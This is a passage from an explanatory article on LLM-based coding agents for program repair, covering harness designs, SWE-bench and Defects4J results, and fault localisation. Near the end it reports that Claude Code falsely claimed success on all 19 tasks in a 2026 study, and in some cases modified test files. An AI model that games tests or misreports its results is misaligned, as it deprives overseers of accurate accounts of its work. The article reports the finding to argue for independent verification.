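# LLM-based agents for program repair and code generation: planning, memory, tools and test feedback

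## What a software-engineering agent is and what it is asked to do

A software-engineering agent is a program that changes other programs. It is built around a large language model, a neural network trained on text and source code to continue whatever text it receives. The model only produces text, and it becomes an agent when other software runs it in a loop. In each round, the model chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a test, and the software carries it out and returns the result as text. The loop repeats until the model stops or reaches a set limit. The surrounding software, called the harness or sometimes the scaffold, supplies the prompts, tools, memory and limits. A run ends in a patch, which is a set of edits to the source code.

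The choice of harness can change results tenfold. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) cites two scores for GPT-4 on the same 300 repair tasks. The model solved 2.7% with an early harness that fetched some files and put them in the prompt, and 28.3% with a later harness named CodeR.

### The loop on one small bug

An issue is a written report of a bug or of a change somebody wants. OpenAI gives one from SymPy, a Python library for algebra, as an example of an issue clear enough to test an agent on. A user reported that the function `kernS`, which reads a formula from a string, crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The report included the lines that triggered the crash, the line of code where it happened (`hit = kern in s`) and the error (local variable `kern` referenced before assignment).

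In one possible run, the model receives the issue and access to the SymPy code. It first writes a sentence of reasoning, which is that the search should start in the module `sympify` because the report imports `kernS` from it. It then issues a tool call, a structured request that the harness executes, to search for the function's name. The harness returns a file and a line number, and this result is called the observation. The model then requests the body of the function, where `kern` gets its value only inside an `if` block and the crashing line comes after the block. Any input that skips the block therefore reaches that line with no value in `kern`. The model has now completed fault localisation, which means finding the files, functions or lines that must change.

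Before editing, the model may write a reproduction test, which fails while the bug is present and should pass once it is fixed. The model then moves the crashing line into the block and sets `hit` to false for inputs that skip the block. It runs the new test, which passes, then runs the older tests for the same module and stops. The full record of reasoning, actions and observations is called the trajectory.

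Someone could have pasted the function into a prompt and asked for a fix in one go. The loop is worth the extra steps when the first guess is wrong, because the next observation can show the mistake. It also lets the model work on code too long for its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at one step. SymPy alone averages about 678,000 lines across the versions measured in *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023).

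### Profile, planning, memory and action

*A Survey on Large Language Model based Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) divided the agent designs of the time into four modules. A 2025 review, *From Language to Action*, called this scheme widely adopted.

The profile module defines the agent's role, usually as text in the prompt ("you fix bugs in Python libraries"). Designers can write profiles by hand, have a model generate them, or take them from data about real people. Handwritten profiles are the familiar kind in software work. For example, ChatDev and MetaGPT, two early systems that imitate a software company, give each agent a job with fixed responsibilities.

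Memory holds information for later steps. Short-term memory is whatever currently stands in the context window, which in the SymPy run means the issue, the search result and the function body. Long-term memory is a store outside the model that the agent can query, and might hold a note from some earlier SymPy bug. Wang and colleagues give a general rule for reading from such a store. For the task at hand, *q*, the agent retrieves the memory *m* that maximises

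α · recency(*q*, *m*) + β · relevance(*q*, *m*) + γ · importance(*m*)

where the Greek letters are weights the designer sets. Importance belongs to the memory itself and does not depend on the task. Many systems in the survey set α and γ to zero and go by relevance alone, for which the similarity between numerical encodings of the task and the memory can serve as the score.

An agent plans by deciding the order of its steps. It can plan without feedback, writing out every step in advance as a single chain or a tree of alternatives, or it can revise the plan as feedback arrives from the environment, a person or another model call. According to the survey, planning without feedback is suitable mainly for simple tasks with few steps. Debugging is seldom that simple, because an agent doesn't know what a function contains until it opens it. The SymPy run uses ReAct, a prompting method that repeats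 a sequence of thought, act and observation, with each observation shaping the next thought.

The action module carries out the agent's decisions, for example by running a search, making an edit or running a test. It comes last in the scheme, and the other three modules influence it. *From Language to Action* adds that actions also change the memory and can update the profile.

*Agents in Software Engineering* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reviews 115 software-engineering papers and instead divides the agent into perception, memory and action. Perception covers how input reaches the model. Code can be represented as a syntax tree or a graph of possible execution paths, but the reviewed agents took it in as plain text. Planning is not a separate component in this scheme. Reasoning counts as an "internal action", along with retrieval and learning, while running tools and talking to people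 are external actions. Memory consists of general knowledge such as documentation, records of the current case and earlier attempts, and the know-how in the model's weights and the agent's own code.

Both schemes name the parts of an agent without establishing what works, and real agents blur those parts (a plan saved to a file is also a memory). The four-part scheme has one practical advantage in experiments, since it treats planning as a separate part that researchers can remove while leaving the rest alone.

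### Repair and generation

In program repair, the agent starts with an existing program and evidence that it is wrong, either a failing test or an issue. In code generation, it starts with a description and must write code that fits it. The standard early tests of generation were small. HumanEval has 164 handwritten problems, and MBPP has about 1,000 entry-level Python exercises (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025, *SWE-Bench Pro*). By contrast, ProgramBench, which the SWE-bench team released in May 2026, tests whether models can write substantial software from scratch.

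Repairing a large code base involves work that a self-contained exercise does not. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the task into understanding the issue, collecting the relevant context, localising the fault, writing one or more candidate patches, and checking the candidates to choose one. The patch must also leave everything else working.

The two kinds of task overlap. Chen and colleagues point out that resolving issues is broader than classic program repair, because an issue may ask for a new feature, a reorganisation of the code or better performance. Of the 2,289 tags that Jimenez and colleagues counted on the issues in their benchmark, 442 marked a bug and 167 a feature request. Most of the rest described something else, such as the part of the project concerned. So an agent that scores well on a "repair" benchmark has also written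 a fair amount of new code.

### From search over edits to agents

Automated repair is older than language models. GenProg, which appeared in 2009, searched for a fix by deleting statements or replacing them with others from the same program until a variant passed the tests. This method assumes that the ingredients of a fix already exist somewhere in the code. Passing the available tests makes a patch plausible, but not necessarily correct. On a benchmark of C bugs, 104 of GenProg's 110 plausible patches were wrong. Later tools narrowed the search with handwritten templates (such as inserting a null check), solvers that work out what condition a fix must satisfy, or patterns learned from human patches. Prophet, which learned from human patches, correctly fixed 18 of 69 real C bugs.

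Language models replaced the search with a guess based on large amounts of code. *A Survey of LLM-based Software Repair* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) classifies 66 systems from January 2022 to April 2026 by where their repair ability comes from and what controls the process. Some rely on fine-tuning, which is further training on repair. Others rely on the prompt, typically showing the model one faulty function and asking for a better one. Procedural systems follow a sequence fixed by the designer, such as localise, patch, test and feed the failures back. In agents, the model chooses the next step. Early prompting work dealt with single functions, but research soon moved to whole repositories. SWE-agent, an influential agent of 2024, resolved 12.5% of the issues in SWE-bench. In July 2025 the SWE-bench team reported 65% on a human-checked subset for mini-SWE-agent, which is 100 lines of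 Python. Because the code around the model is so short, most of the ability presumably comes from the model.

### How the main benchmarks work

Defects4J, the main benchmark for Java program repair, collects real bugs from open-source projects. Each entry pairs the faulty program with the developers' fix and a test suite in which the bug makes at least one test fail. A repair tool can run these tests as it works. A patch that passes them all is called plausible, and researchers then usually compare it with the developers' fix to decide whether it is correct. Of 395 developer patches in the collection, 92% change a single file, and the median patch is four lines long. Papers differ in what information they give a tool at the start, particularly whether they include the location of the fault, and Yang and colleagues warn against ranking systems by scores that rest on different assumptions.

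SWE-bench, from 2023, moved the task to whole repositories. Jimenez and colleagues began with about 93,000 pull requests (proposed changes that a project's maintainers review) from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the 11,407 that had been merged, resolved an issue and changed test files. They then ran the tests before and after each change, and dropped cases that would not install or in which no test went from failing to passing. They also dropped cases whose tests called functions introduced by the fix itself, because a solver could not be expected to guess the names. This left 2,294 tasks. The average task has an issue of 195 words, a code base of 438,000 lines, and a reference fix of 33 lines across 1.7 files. The median fix is about 15 lines in one function.

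The agent gets the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. It does not get the tests that will grade it, and for that reason they go by the name of hidden tests. They fall into two groups:

- **Fail-to-pass tests** fail on the old code and pass with the developers' fix. They check that the patch deals with the issue. For the SymPy bug, the test asserts that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` equals `2*x/(x-1)`.
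- **Pass-to-pass tests** pass both before and after the developers' fix. They check that the patch has not broken anything else. The median task has 51 of them and a single fail-to-pass test.

To grade a patch, the evaluation software restores the old code, installs it, adds the hidden tests, applies the patch and runs the tests. The task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes, and a missing test counts as a failure. A patch that fixes the bug but breaks one old test therefore scores the same as one that does nothing. The benchmark's score, the resolve rate, is the share of tasks resolved.

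The first scores were very low. In the original experiments, a keyword search picked files to fill the prompt, and the model wrote its patch in one go, with no loop. The best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. When the researchers gave it exactly the files that the developers had edited, it resolved only 4.8%. Raising the context limit from 13,000 to 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) brought in more of the right files but lowered Claude 2's rate to 1.22%.

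Running all 2,294 tasks is expensive, so the same team released SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks that are more self-contained and concentrate on bug fixes. SWE-bench Verified followed in August 2024 to remove tasks that no one could fairly solve. OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewing each one, and discarded any task in which at least one reviewer saw a serious problem. This removed 68.3% of them, mostly for tests that might reject valid solutions or for issues that left out necessary details. Verified contains 500 of the remaining tasks. GPT-4o, in the best harness tried, solved 16% of the full benchmark and 33.2% of Verified. Verified's easier mix of tasks explains only part of that difference, since scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty.

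By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) argued against reporting these scores because of flawed tests and contamination, which means that tasks or solutions are in a model's training data. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but OpenAI later retracted that recommendation because SWE-bench Pro also had flaws.

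Deng and colleagues at the data company Scale AI built Pro to provide harder tasks that models had not already seen. Of the 500 tasks in Verified, 161 need a change of only one or two lines, whereas the average reference fix in Pro changes 107 lines across 4.1 files. Pro's 1,865 tasks come from 41 repositories and form three sets: 731 public tasks, 858 that the company holds back to check for overfitting, and 276 from the private code of startups. The open-source repositories all carry licences such as the GPL, which the team expects to deter companies from training on them. The private code is the stronger safeguard because the licences do not technically prevent training.

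Grading in Pro uses the same two groups of tests, but the agent gets more information. People rewrote each problem statement, added a list of requirements and specified any names the tests depend on. Pro therefore measures an agent's ability to implement a detailed specification more than its ability to interpret a vague report. In 2025, with models run in the same harness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved the most public tasks, at 43.6%. GPT-5 resolved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the commercial ones.

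Coding agents are also in everyday use outside benchmarks. Deng and colleagues described them in 2025 as "widely adopted" in software development, but gave no usage figures. The research literature has grown large. For their November 2026 survey, Chen and colleagues started with 849 papers that cite SWE-bench and ended with 133 studies of automated issue resolution.

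## Choosing who controls the repair: fixed pipeline, guided agent or free agent

The designer of a repair system must decide early how much of the work to plan in advance and how much to leave to the model. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) sorts the systems on two public SWE-bench rankings by this choice. In a fixed pipeline, which the paper calls "fixed execution", a program runs the same steps in the same order every time and calls the model only to fill in the answers. In a guided agent ("scaffolded execution"), a person defines the stages and the permitted moves between them, and the model makes decisions within that structure. In a free agent ("emergent autonomy"), the model receives a goal and a set of actions and chooses the order itself. A fixed pipeline is not strictly an agent, but it is the natural baseline for evaluating agents.

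### RepairAgent, a guided agent

RepairAgent, which repairs Java bugs with GPT-3.5, is an unusually clear example of the four-part scheme of profile, planning, memory and action. Bouzenia, Devanbu and Pradel (2024) presented RepairAgent as the first autonomous agent for program repair. Earlier tools ran a fixed loop in which they asked the model for a patch, ran the tests, added the failures to the prompt and asked again. RepairAgent gives the model tools to look at other files, which it cannot do in such a loop.

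The prompt has eight sections. Four stay the same throughout a run: the role, goals, guidelines and reply format. The role section is the profile module, and describes the model as an expert in Java bugs who must work without help from a user. The goals include trying simple fixes before complicated ones. The guidelines cover common kinds of fix, with examples, and include a warning that the budget is limited (40 cycles by default). The other four sections change: the current state, the tools available in that state, the information gathered so far, and the last command with its result. The gathered information serves as the agent's memory.

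A finite state machine, a fixed set of states with rules for moving between them, sets much of the agent's plan. The agent starts in "understand the bug", where it reads the failing tests and the code around the fault. Once the model states a hypothesis about the cause, the agent moves to "collect information to fix the bug". When it applies a patch, it moves to "try to fix the bug", and from there it can return to either earlier state. The final state is "done". The designer limits which tools the model can use in each state, while the model decides when to move on. Bouzenia and colleagues added the states because the model often explored aimlessly without them.

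The action module consists of 14 tools. Four read code, returning a range of lines, the outline of a file, a method, or the failing tests. Two search the project, one for keywords and the other for calls similar to a given one. Another uses a model to write the body of a method. Three more run the tests, return the location of the fault, and apply a patch, respectively. The last four let the model state a hypothesis, discard it, go back for more information, or mark the job as finished.

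One bug in the Closure project shows how a cycle works. RepairAgent fixed it, but three earlier tools did not. The second argument was wrong in the call `cfa.createEdge(fromNode, Branch.UNCOND, finallyNode)`.

1. The middleware, which is the part of the harness between the model and the tools, sends the current prompt to the model.
2. The model replies in a structured format with its thoughts and one command. For this bug it chose `find_similar_api_calls` and supplied the faulty call. The middleware corrects small slips in a reply, such as `path` where the tool expects `file_path`. If it can't work out what the model meant, or if the model has repeated an earlier command exactly, it reports the problem and starts a new cycle.
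3. The middleware runs the tool in an isolated environment. The search found a call in another file that passed `Branch.ON_EX` instead of `Branch.UNCOND`.
4. The middleware adds this result to the gathered information, updates the state and the list of tools, and replaces the record of the last command. The next cycle begins with the new prompt.

The model later used `Branch.ON_EX` in its patch, which was correct.

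RepairAgent is a guided agent, but its `write_fix` tool contains a small fixed pipeline that produces most of the candidate patches. When the model calls `write_fix`, the tool applies the patch, runs the test suite, and undoes the change if a test fails. It also requests up to 30 variants of the patch and tests each distinct one, because many attempts are almost right. RepairAgent therefore generated an average of 117 patches per bug with only about 35 tool calls.

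On Defects4J, RepairAgent produced plausible patches for 186 of the 835 bugs and correct ones for 164. Of the correct patches, 116 matched the developers' fix exactly, and the researchers manually judged the other 48 to be equivalent. A typical bug used about 270,000 tokens, which cost 14 cents at March 2024 prices. Failed repairs used far more tokens than successful ones (315,000 against 21,000) because the agent keeps collecting information when it has no fix.

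ChatRepair, a fixed feedback loop that used the same model, repaired 162 bugs. This near tie with RepairAgent is hard to interpret because ChatRepair attempted only 337 bugs, according to its paper's title. ChatRepair repaired more of the bugs that needed a one-line change (133 against 115), while RepairAgent repaired more of those that needed changes to several lines in one file (46 against 29). Bouzenia and colleagues noticed that their agent sometimes proposed complicated fixes for simple bugs.

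RepairAgent's score also depends on its localisation tool, which by default returns the exact files and lines that need to change. Researchers in program repair commonly assume this information is available, but a developer with a new bug report doesn't have it, and may not have the failing test that Defects4J supplies either. To see how much the location and other parts of the design mattered, RepairAgent's creators reran the agent on 100 randomly chosen bugs, changing one thing at a time.

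| Version of RepairAgent | Correct fixes (of 100) | Model cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full system, fault location supplied | 21 | $16 |
| Fault location estimated from test runs | 16 | $29 |
| No state machine | 14 | $31 |
| No search tools | 11 | $28 |
| New information kept for one cycle only | 6 | $8 |

Without the state machine, the model often proposed a fix immediately, usually a wrong one. It repeated commands and got file and function names wrong when it had no lasting memory. With only 100 bugs, the state machine's gain of seven fixes could be partly luck, but the gain of fifteen from memory is harder to attribute to luck.

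The researchers also tested RepairAgent on 100 newer Java bugs, all from after GPT-3.5's training data ends. It fixed 13 of them: nine of the 19 one-line bugs and four of the other 81. They concluded that contamination had not affected the Defects4J result much. The newer bugs need larger changes, which may well explain the lower score, but the comparison can't rule out contamination.

### Agentless, a fixed pipeline

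A few months later, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, asked whether software engineering needed agents. They argued that custom tools are easy to design badly and easy for a model to misuse. They also noted that a run can take 30 or 40 turns, which makes it hard to find the decision that went wrong. Models were also poor at discarding misleading feedback, so one bad step could spoil everything after it. Their alternative runs three stages in a fixed order.

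In the localisation stage, the pipeline first gives the model the issue and the project's folder tree, and the model lists suspicious files. A similarity search over the code suggests more files, and the pipeline keeps three. The model then gets only the class and function headers from those files and picks the relevant ones. Finally, it gets the full code of the selected classes and functions and picks the places to edit. The pipeline repeats this last step to get four sets of locations, in case one is wrong.

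In the repair stage, the model writes ten patches for each of the four sets, 40 in total. Each patch consists of a piece of existing code and its replacement, so the model doesn't have to rewrite whole functions.

The pipeline then chooses among the 40 patches. The model makes judgements throughout, but the pipeline determines each next step. The model writes 40 versions of a reproduction test, and the pipeline runs them on the unrepaired code, discards those that fail to show the bug, and keeps the most common of the rest. The pipeline also runs the project's existing tests and asks the model which of them a correct fix might legitimately change. It sets those tests aside, keeps the patches that break the fewest of the others, and then narrows these to the patches that pass the reproduction test. Finally, it selects the patch that occurs most often, ignoring differences in spacing and comments.

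With GPT-4o, Agentless resolved 96 of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite (32%) at an average cost of $0.70 per issue. This was the best score of any open-source system at the time, although commercial systems had reached 43%. In the same comparison, SWE-agent, a free agent, resolved 18.3% with the same model at an average cost of $2.53.

These scores are now out of date, and even in 2024 they were weaker evidence about control than they seem. Agentless chose from 40 patches, and extra attempts help free and guided agents too. AutoCodeRover, for example, resolved 19% of the same issues in one run and 26% when a success in any of three runs counted. The 26% assumes a perfect way of picking the right patch, so comparing it with Agentless's 32% isn't fair, but it does show that part of any such gap can come from sampling more patches.

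A fixed order also makes mistakes hard to undo. *PatchPilot* (2025) notes that Agentless cannot revise its diagnosis, patches or reproduction tests when no candidate passes validation. These tests were often wrong. Xia and colleagues got a test that reproduced the problem for 213 of the 300 issues, but only 94 of them accepted the developers' own fix. An agent that saw a test fail for the wrong reason could rewrite it, whereas Agentless can only fall back on the project's existing tests. PatchPilot keeps human-designed stages but adds one in which the model uses the validation results to improve partly correct patches. By May 2025 it had reached 64.6% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 50.8% for the later Agentless 1.5, though the two entries may have used different models.

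### AutoCodeRover and SWE-agent, with tools for searching and editing

*AutoCodeRover* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) runs two stages in a fixed order, searching and then patching, but lets the model choose the searches. It provides seven tools for finding a class, method or snippet of code, either across the project or within a named file or class. The tools use the program's syntax tree, so they can return a complete method or just the outline of a long class. In each of up to ten rounds, the model requests searches, then uses the results to decide whether it has enough context to understand the issue. A second agent then writes the patch, with up to three attempts to produce one that applies cleanly.

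An issue from Django, a Python web framework, shows what the model contributes. The issue asked for the form field `ModelChoiceField` to include the invalid value in its error message. The model looked up that class and the similar `ModelMultipleChoiceField`, and guessed that a method named `clean` would be relevant. The search found no such method in `ModelChoiceField`, but the class outline listed `to_python` and `validate`, which the issue had not mentioned. The model requested both and found that `to_python` raised the error without the value. Its patch differed from the developers' but passed their tests. A pipeline can use search results to choose the next search in this way only if its designer has anticipated that kind of sequence.

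With GPT-4, AutoCodeRover resolved 57 of the 300 Lite issues at $0.43 each, against 54 at $2.51 for SWE-agent. The two systems resolved quite different issues, with 26 resolved only by AutoCodeRover and 23 only by SWE-agent. AutoCodeRover failed on those 23 mainly because the model called search tools that did not exist, such as one for finding a file, and sometimes failed to make a valid call even after receiving an error message. A narrow set of tools saves tokens, but it can lead to failures when the model needs a tool outside the set.

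*SWE-agent* (2024) has no stages. Its designers at Princeton focused on the agent-computer interface, a set of commands made for a model to use. The model can search for files, navigate and edit them, and run shell commands. It follows the ReAct pattern, with one command per step. The edit command includes a linter, which checks code for errors without running it, so the model gets immediate feedback if an edit has introduced a mistake. The designers therefore control how the code is shown to the model and what feedback follows an edit, while the model decides what to search for, when to start editing, whether to write a test and when to stop.

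SWE-agent's later scores show how much the early case against free agents depended on the models of the time. It resolved 18% of Lite with GPT-4 and 23% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. According to Martinez and Franch, it reached 56.7% with Claude 4 Sonnet in 2025. The harness may also have changed, but the model still chose every step.

### mini-SWE-agent, with only a shell

The SWE-agent team later removed most of the interface. According to Gulati's *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025), the only tool is bash, a standard command line. The harness extracts the command from the model's ordinary text and runs it, rather than using the structured tool calls that models now support. To read or edit a file, the model has to know the right shell command or write a script.

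The designer of a free agent still writes the prompt, sets up the environment and sets the limits, but doesn't add stages, special search tools or edit checks. SWE-bench uses mini-SWE-agent to compare models for this reason, since differences in score then come from the model and not from the harness.

Mini-swe-agent also scores well on SWE-bench Verified. In July 2025 it reached 65% with Claude Sonnet 4, for which Anthropic had reported about 70% in its own harness. Its project page now gives a score above 74% and lists Gemini 3 Pro at 74%. Elaborate interfaces compensated for weaknesses in 2024 models, and newer models need much less of that help on this kind of task.

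| System | What the designer decides | What the model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Agentless | Every step, its order, the number of samples and how to choose the final patch | Which files and lines look suspicious, what the patches and tests contain |
| AutoCodeRover | Search before patching, seven search tools, limits on rounds and retries | What to look up, when the search is sufficient, where and how to edit |
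| RepairAgent | States, tools allowed in each, automatic testing and variants of patches | The next tool, when to change state, when to drop a hypothesis |
| SWE-agent | Commands, how results appear, checks on edits | The order of all steps, whether to test, when to stop |
| mini-SWE-agent | Prompt, shell environment, limits | Nearly everything else, including how to search and edit |

### What the public rankings show

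Martinez and Franch examined 178 entries from 80 systems on the Lite and Verified rankings up to July 2025. Companies often publish little about how their systems work, so the researchers pieced the designs together from papers, blog posts and the files submitted with each entry. They could not classify 26 of the entries.

On Verified, fixed pipelines without any agent had a median score of 24.7% and a best score of 50.8%. Guided single agents had a median of 56% and a best of 70.8%, while free single agents had a median of 54.2% and a best of 73.2%. The top entry scored 75.2% with a mixed design, a fixed sequence of stages that contains several agents. AgentScope, which also has a mixed design, scored 63.4%. It always reproduces the issue, fixes it and then tests the fix, but a separate agent chooses its own actions in each stage.

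The fixed pipelines without agents scored significantly lower than three of the other groups on Verified. On Lite, the differences between designs were not statistically significant. Neither result isolates the effect of who controls the repair, because submitters chose their own models and submitted at different times. The pipeline group includes the first SWE-bench baselines, which used models as weak as Claude 2, while many free agents were submitted later with Claude 3.7 or Claude 4. The rankings show that a strong model can do well in several designs, but not which design would be best for a given model.

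### A controlled comparison in 2026

Xu, Sheng and colleagues (2026) held more of these factors constant in *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching*. They built a fixed workflow, a single agent and a multi-agent system in one framework, and ran each with GPT-5 and with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their free agent was Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, which they ran only with Sonnet 4.5.

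The 19 tasks came from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Each was a security flaw in a large Java project such as Log4j or ZooKeeper. The systems received the source code, an input that triggered the flaw, the code change that had introduced it, and a set of functional tests. A patch counted as correct if the input no longer caused a crash and the functional tests passed.

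The fixed workflow uses the crash report to extract suspicious functions, asks the model for corrected versions and tests them. If a version fails, the workflow adds the failure to the prompt and tries again. The single agent chooses freely among structured tools for searching, editing and testing. The multi-agent system divides the work between roles such as root-cause analysis, patch writing and reflection on failures, and the designer limits which role can follow which. Claude Code has general tools, mainly a shell and a file reader, and can keep its own to-do list.

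| System | Fixed with GPT-5 (of 19) | Fixed with Sonnet 4.5 (of 19) | Median tokens per fix, Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | 12 | 10 | 37,000 |
| Single agent | 12 | 13 | 95,000 |
| Multi-agent system | 13 | 8 | 111,000 |
| Claude Code | not tested | 16 | 179,000 |

With GPT-5, the fixed workflow used a median of about 8,000 tokens, the single agent about 10,000 and the multi-agent system 92,000. The medians come from the study's figures for individual tasks, which leave out two of the 19.

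Claude Code used the most tokens on a typical fix, which fits Xu and colleagues' description of it as the heaviest user, but the single agent used more on average. Four of the single agent's 13 fixes with Sonnet 4.5 took more than 500,000 tokens each, including two that took more than two million. Its average was about 500,000, against 213,000 for Claude Code, which never used more than 367,000 on a fix. Claude Code, the free agent, was therefore expensive but fairly predictable, which matters to someone paying for thousands of runs.

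Although it used fewer tokens, the fixed workflow with GPT-5 took about 15 minutes at the median and 81 minutes in the worst case, while Claude Code took between three and twelve minutes on the tasks it solved. The fixed workflow was slower because building the projects and running tests can take far longer than the model's replies.

The researchers attribute Claude Code's lead to its general tools. It could write its own scripts for searching the code, while the single agent was limited to the searches its designers provided. In one failed run, the single agent read source code 138 times, made four edits and never tested a patch. This explanation is plausible and fits AutoCodeRover's trouble with missing tools. However, Claude Code is a finished product with its own prompts and method of compressing long histories, so the two agents differ in much more than their degree of freedom. Experiments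 that vary one part of a harness at a time can better separate these causes.

There are other reasons to treat the study's results with caution. The gap between 16 and 13 is only three bugs. Every system was told which code change had introduced the flaw, a large hint about where to look that probably helped the fixed workflow most. The effect of changing the model also varied by design. Switching from GPT-5 to Sonnet 4.5 reduced the multi-agent system's fixes from 13 to eight but raised the single agent's from 12 to 13.

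Claude Code also reported success on all 19 tasks, but when the researchers ran the tests themselves, they found three cases in which the patched program failed functional tests or the agent had modified test files. In a ZooKeeper task, malformed server addresses could send the program into an endless loop. Claude Code made one change and stopped without trying all the inputs that triggered the flaw. The multi-agent system with GPT-5 fixed that bug.

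### What speaks for each choice now

For a difficult repair with a strong model, a free agent is the sensible place to start. It had the best result in the 2026 comparison, and mini-SWE-agent shows that the harness can be very small. The designer has less code to maintain and doesn't have to predict what the model will need to look up. However, a free agent uses more tokens on a typical task and gives the designer less control over what it checks before it stops.

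Fixed pipelines are still useful when the task is narrow, when there are enough tasks for token costs to matter, or when someone must be able to trace exactly what happened. They also suit training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a paper on training general reasoning models, uses a version of Agentless with simpler localisation. The model then puts more of its reasoning into the repair, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results, can focus on the single skill of writing the patch. It is harder to tell which action deserved the reward when training a free agent, because its runs are long.

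The case for guiding an agent through stages has changed the most. RepairAgent's state machine kept GPT-3.5 from wandering, but that is weak evidence that a 2026 model needs one. A separate question is whether a model follows the plan it is given. Some rules are still worth enforcing. Claude Code's three false reports of success suggest that the harness should run the tests itself at the end, from a copy that the agent cannot edit, even if it leaves every step of the repair to the model.

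## Finding the fault and explaining the failure to the agent

An issue describes a symptom, and the code responsible may be several calls away. With only the issue and the code, an agent can search the project's text or follow its structure to find the fault. If a test already reproduces the bug, the agent can also compare failing runs with passing ones. Once it has found suspicious code, it can use the project's history to learn how that code came about.

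### Searching the code

Command-line coding agents still find code mostly by matching text, according to *LARGER* (2026). They usually search for words from the issue with grep, a program that lists every line containing a given word or pattern, as in the SymPy example. The localisation agent in *SWE-Adept* (2026) follows a more structured routine. It starts with the file and function names in the issue, or with partial names if the issue gives none. It then follows the chain of dependencies that looks most relevant, reading outlines first and loading full code only for shortlisted places.

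Text search misses connections between parts of a codebase that share no words. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a timeout in a configuration file that affects a database connection pool and a load balancer in different modules. Lin, Zhou and colleagues also found that agents often stopped at the line that calls a function and never reached the internal function that needed the fix.

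Agents built around a map of which functions call which have not done better than agents that use text search. Lin and colleagues compared LocAgent, which searches a code graph, with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which uses grep. Both ran the same model on 274 SWE-bench Lite issues. The first five functions Codex named included every function that needed changing in 83.2% of cases, compared with 59.5% for LocAgent. The researchers then gave Codex structural facts as comments in the source files, such as a list of the functions that call a given function. The comments added 2.2 percentage points, roughly halved the variation between runs, and increased input tokens by about 10%. They chose comments because the agent had seldom used an optional call-graph tool in a pilot.

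*How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?* (Bellam, 2026) tested nine open models on 500 SWE-bench tasks, first with only grep and file reading, then with a code graph and an embedding search added. The embedding search finds definitions whose numerical encoding resembles the query's. A task counted as a success if the model's first ten suggestions covered every function that needed changing. The extra tools raised the success rate of a 4-billion-parameter model from 11.4% to 21.4%. A 32-billion-parameter model went from 28.9% to 31.4%, which narrowly missed the study's threshold for a real effect. Placebo tools that looked identical but returned random code from the same project didn't help, so the gain came from the information itself. The embedding search accounted for nearly all of the gain. The large model usually found the right code with grep anyway, while the smallest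 models often failed to use the right code even when it was in their context.

### Comparing passing and failing tests

Statistical fault localisation ranks lines of code by how closely running them goes together with failure. It needs no language model. A tool runs the tests, records which lines each one executes, and gives every line a score. One of the most common formulas is Ochiai, which Smytzek and Zeller (2026), in *How do Execution Features Improve Statistical Fault Localization?*, trace to molecular biology:

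Ochiai(line) = f / √(F · (f + p))

Here *f* is the number of failing tests that run the line, *p* is the number of passing tests that run it, and *F* is the total number of failing tests. The score is 1 for a line that every failing test runs and no passing test runs, and 0 for a line that no failing test runs.

Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses*, illustrate the method with a function called `middle`, which should return whichever of three numbers is neither the smallest nor the largest. One way to write it, with a bug in line 6, is:

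```
 1  def middle(x, y, z):
 2      if y < z:
 3          if x < y:
 4              return y
 5          elif x < z:
 6              return y      # should be x
 7      else:
 8          if x > y:
 9              return y
10          elif x > z:
11              return x
12      return z
```

Suppose there are six tests. The calls `middle(2, 1, 3)` and `middle(5, 3, 8)` fail because they return 1 and 3 instead of 2 and 5. `middle(1, 1, 3)`, `middle(1, 2, 3)`, `middle(3, 1, 2)` and `middle(3, 2, 1)` pass. Both failing tests run lines 2, 3, 5 and 6, so these lines differ only in which passing tests run them.

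| Line | Failing tests that run it | Passing tests that run it | Ochiai score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2/√12 = 0.58 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2/√10 = 0.63 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2/√8 = 0.71 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 2/√6 = 0.82 |

Line 6 correctly ranks first, but its score doesn't show what is wrong with it. The passing call `middle(1, 1, 3)` also runs line 6 and returns the right answer because `x` and `y` happen to be equal. In both failing calls, `y` is smaller than `x` when line 6 runs. That relation explains the failure and suggests the fix, but the score doesn't reflect it because Ochiai counts only whether a line ran.

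On real bugs, even the location is often wrong. Smytzek and Zeller tested five formulas for ranking suspicious lines on 310 Python bugs. A line that the developers later changed ranked first for 15.3% of the bugs and in the top ten for 47.3%. One difficulty is that 72% of the bugs had only one failing test, and a single failing run can differ from the passing runs in many ways, some of which are only symptoms. *Studying the Impact of Early Test Termination Due to Assertion Failure* (2025) points out that tests also tend to stop at their first failed check, so faulty code that would have run afterwards can score 0.

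Smytzek and Zeller tried to improve the ranking by using more facts about each run, including the values of variables and the outcomes of conditions. Weighting the ranking formulas by these facts raised the share of faults ranked first to only 16.1%. A ranker trained on bugs from other projects to use these facts reached 29%. The same kind of facts has proved much more useful when given to an agent to explain the failure.

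### How FORECAST builds a diagnosis

FORECAST, which Smytzek and colleagues presented in November 2026, writes a short description of how the failing runs differ from the passing ones and adds it to the issue. It uses no language model and does not change the agent.

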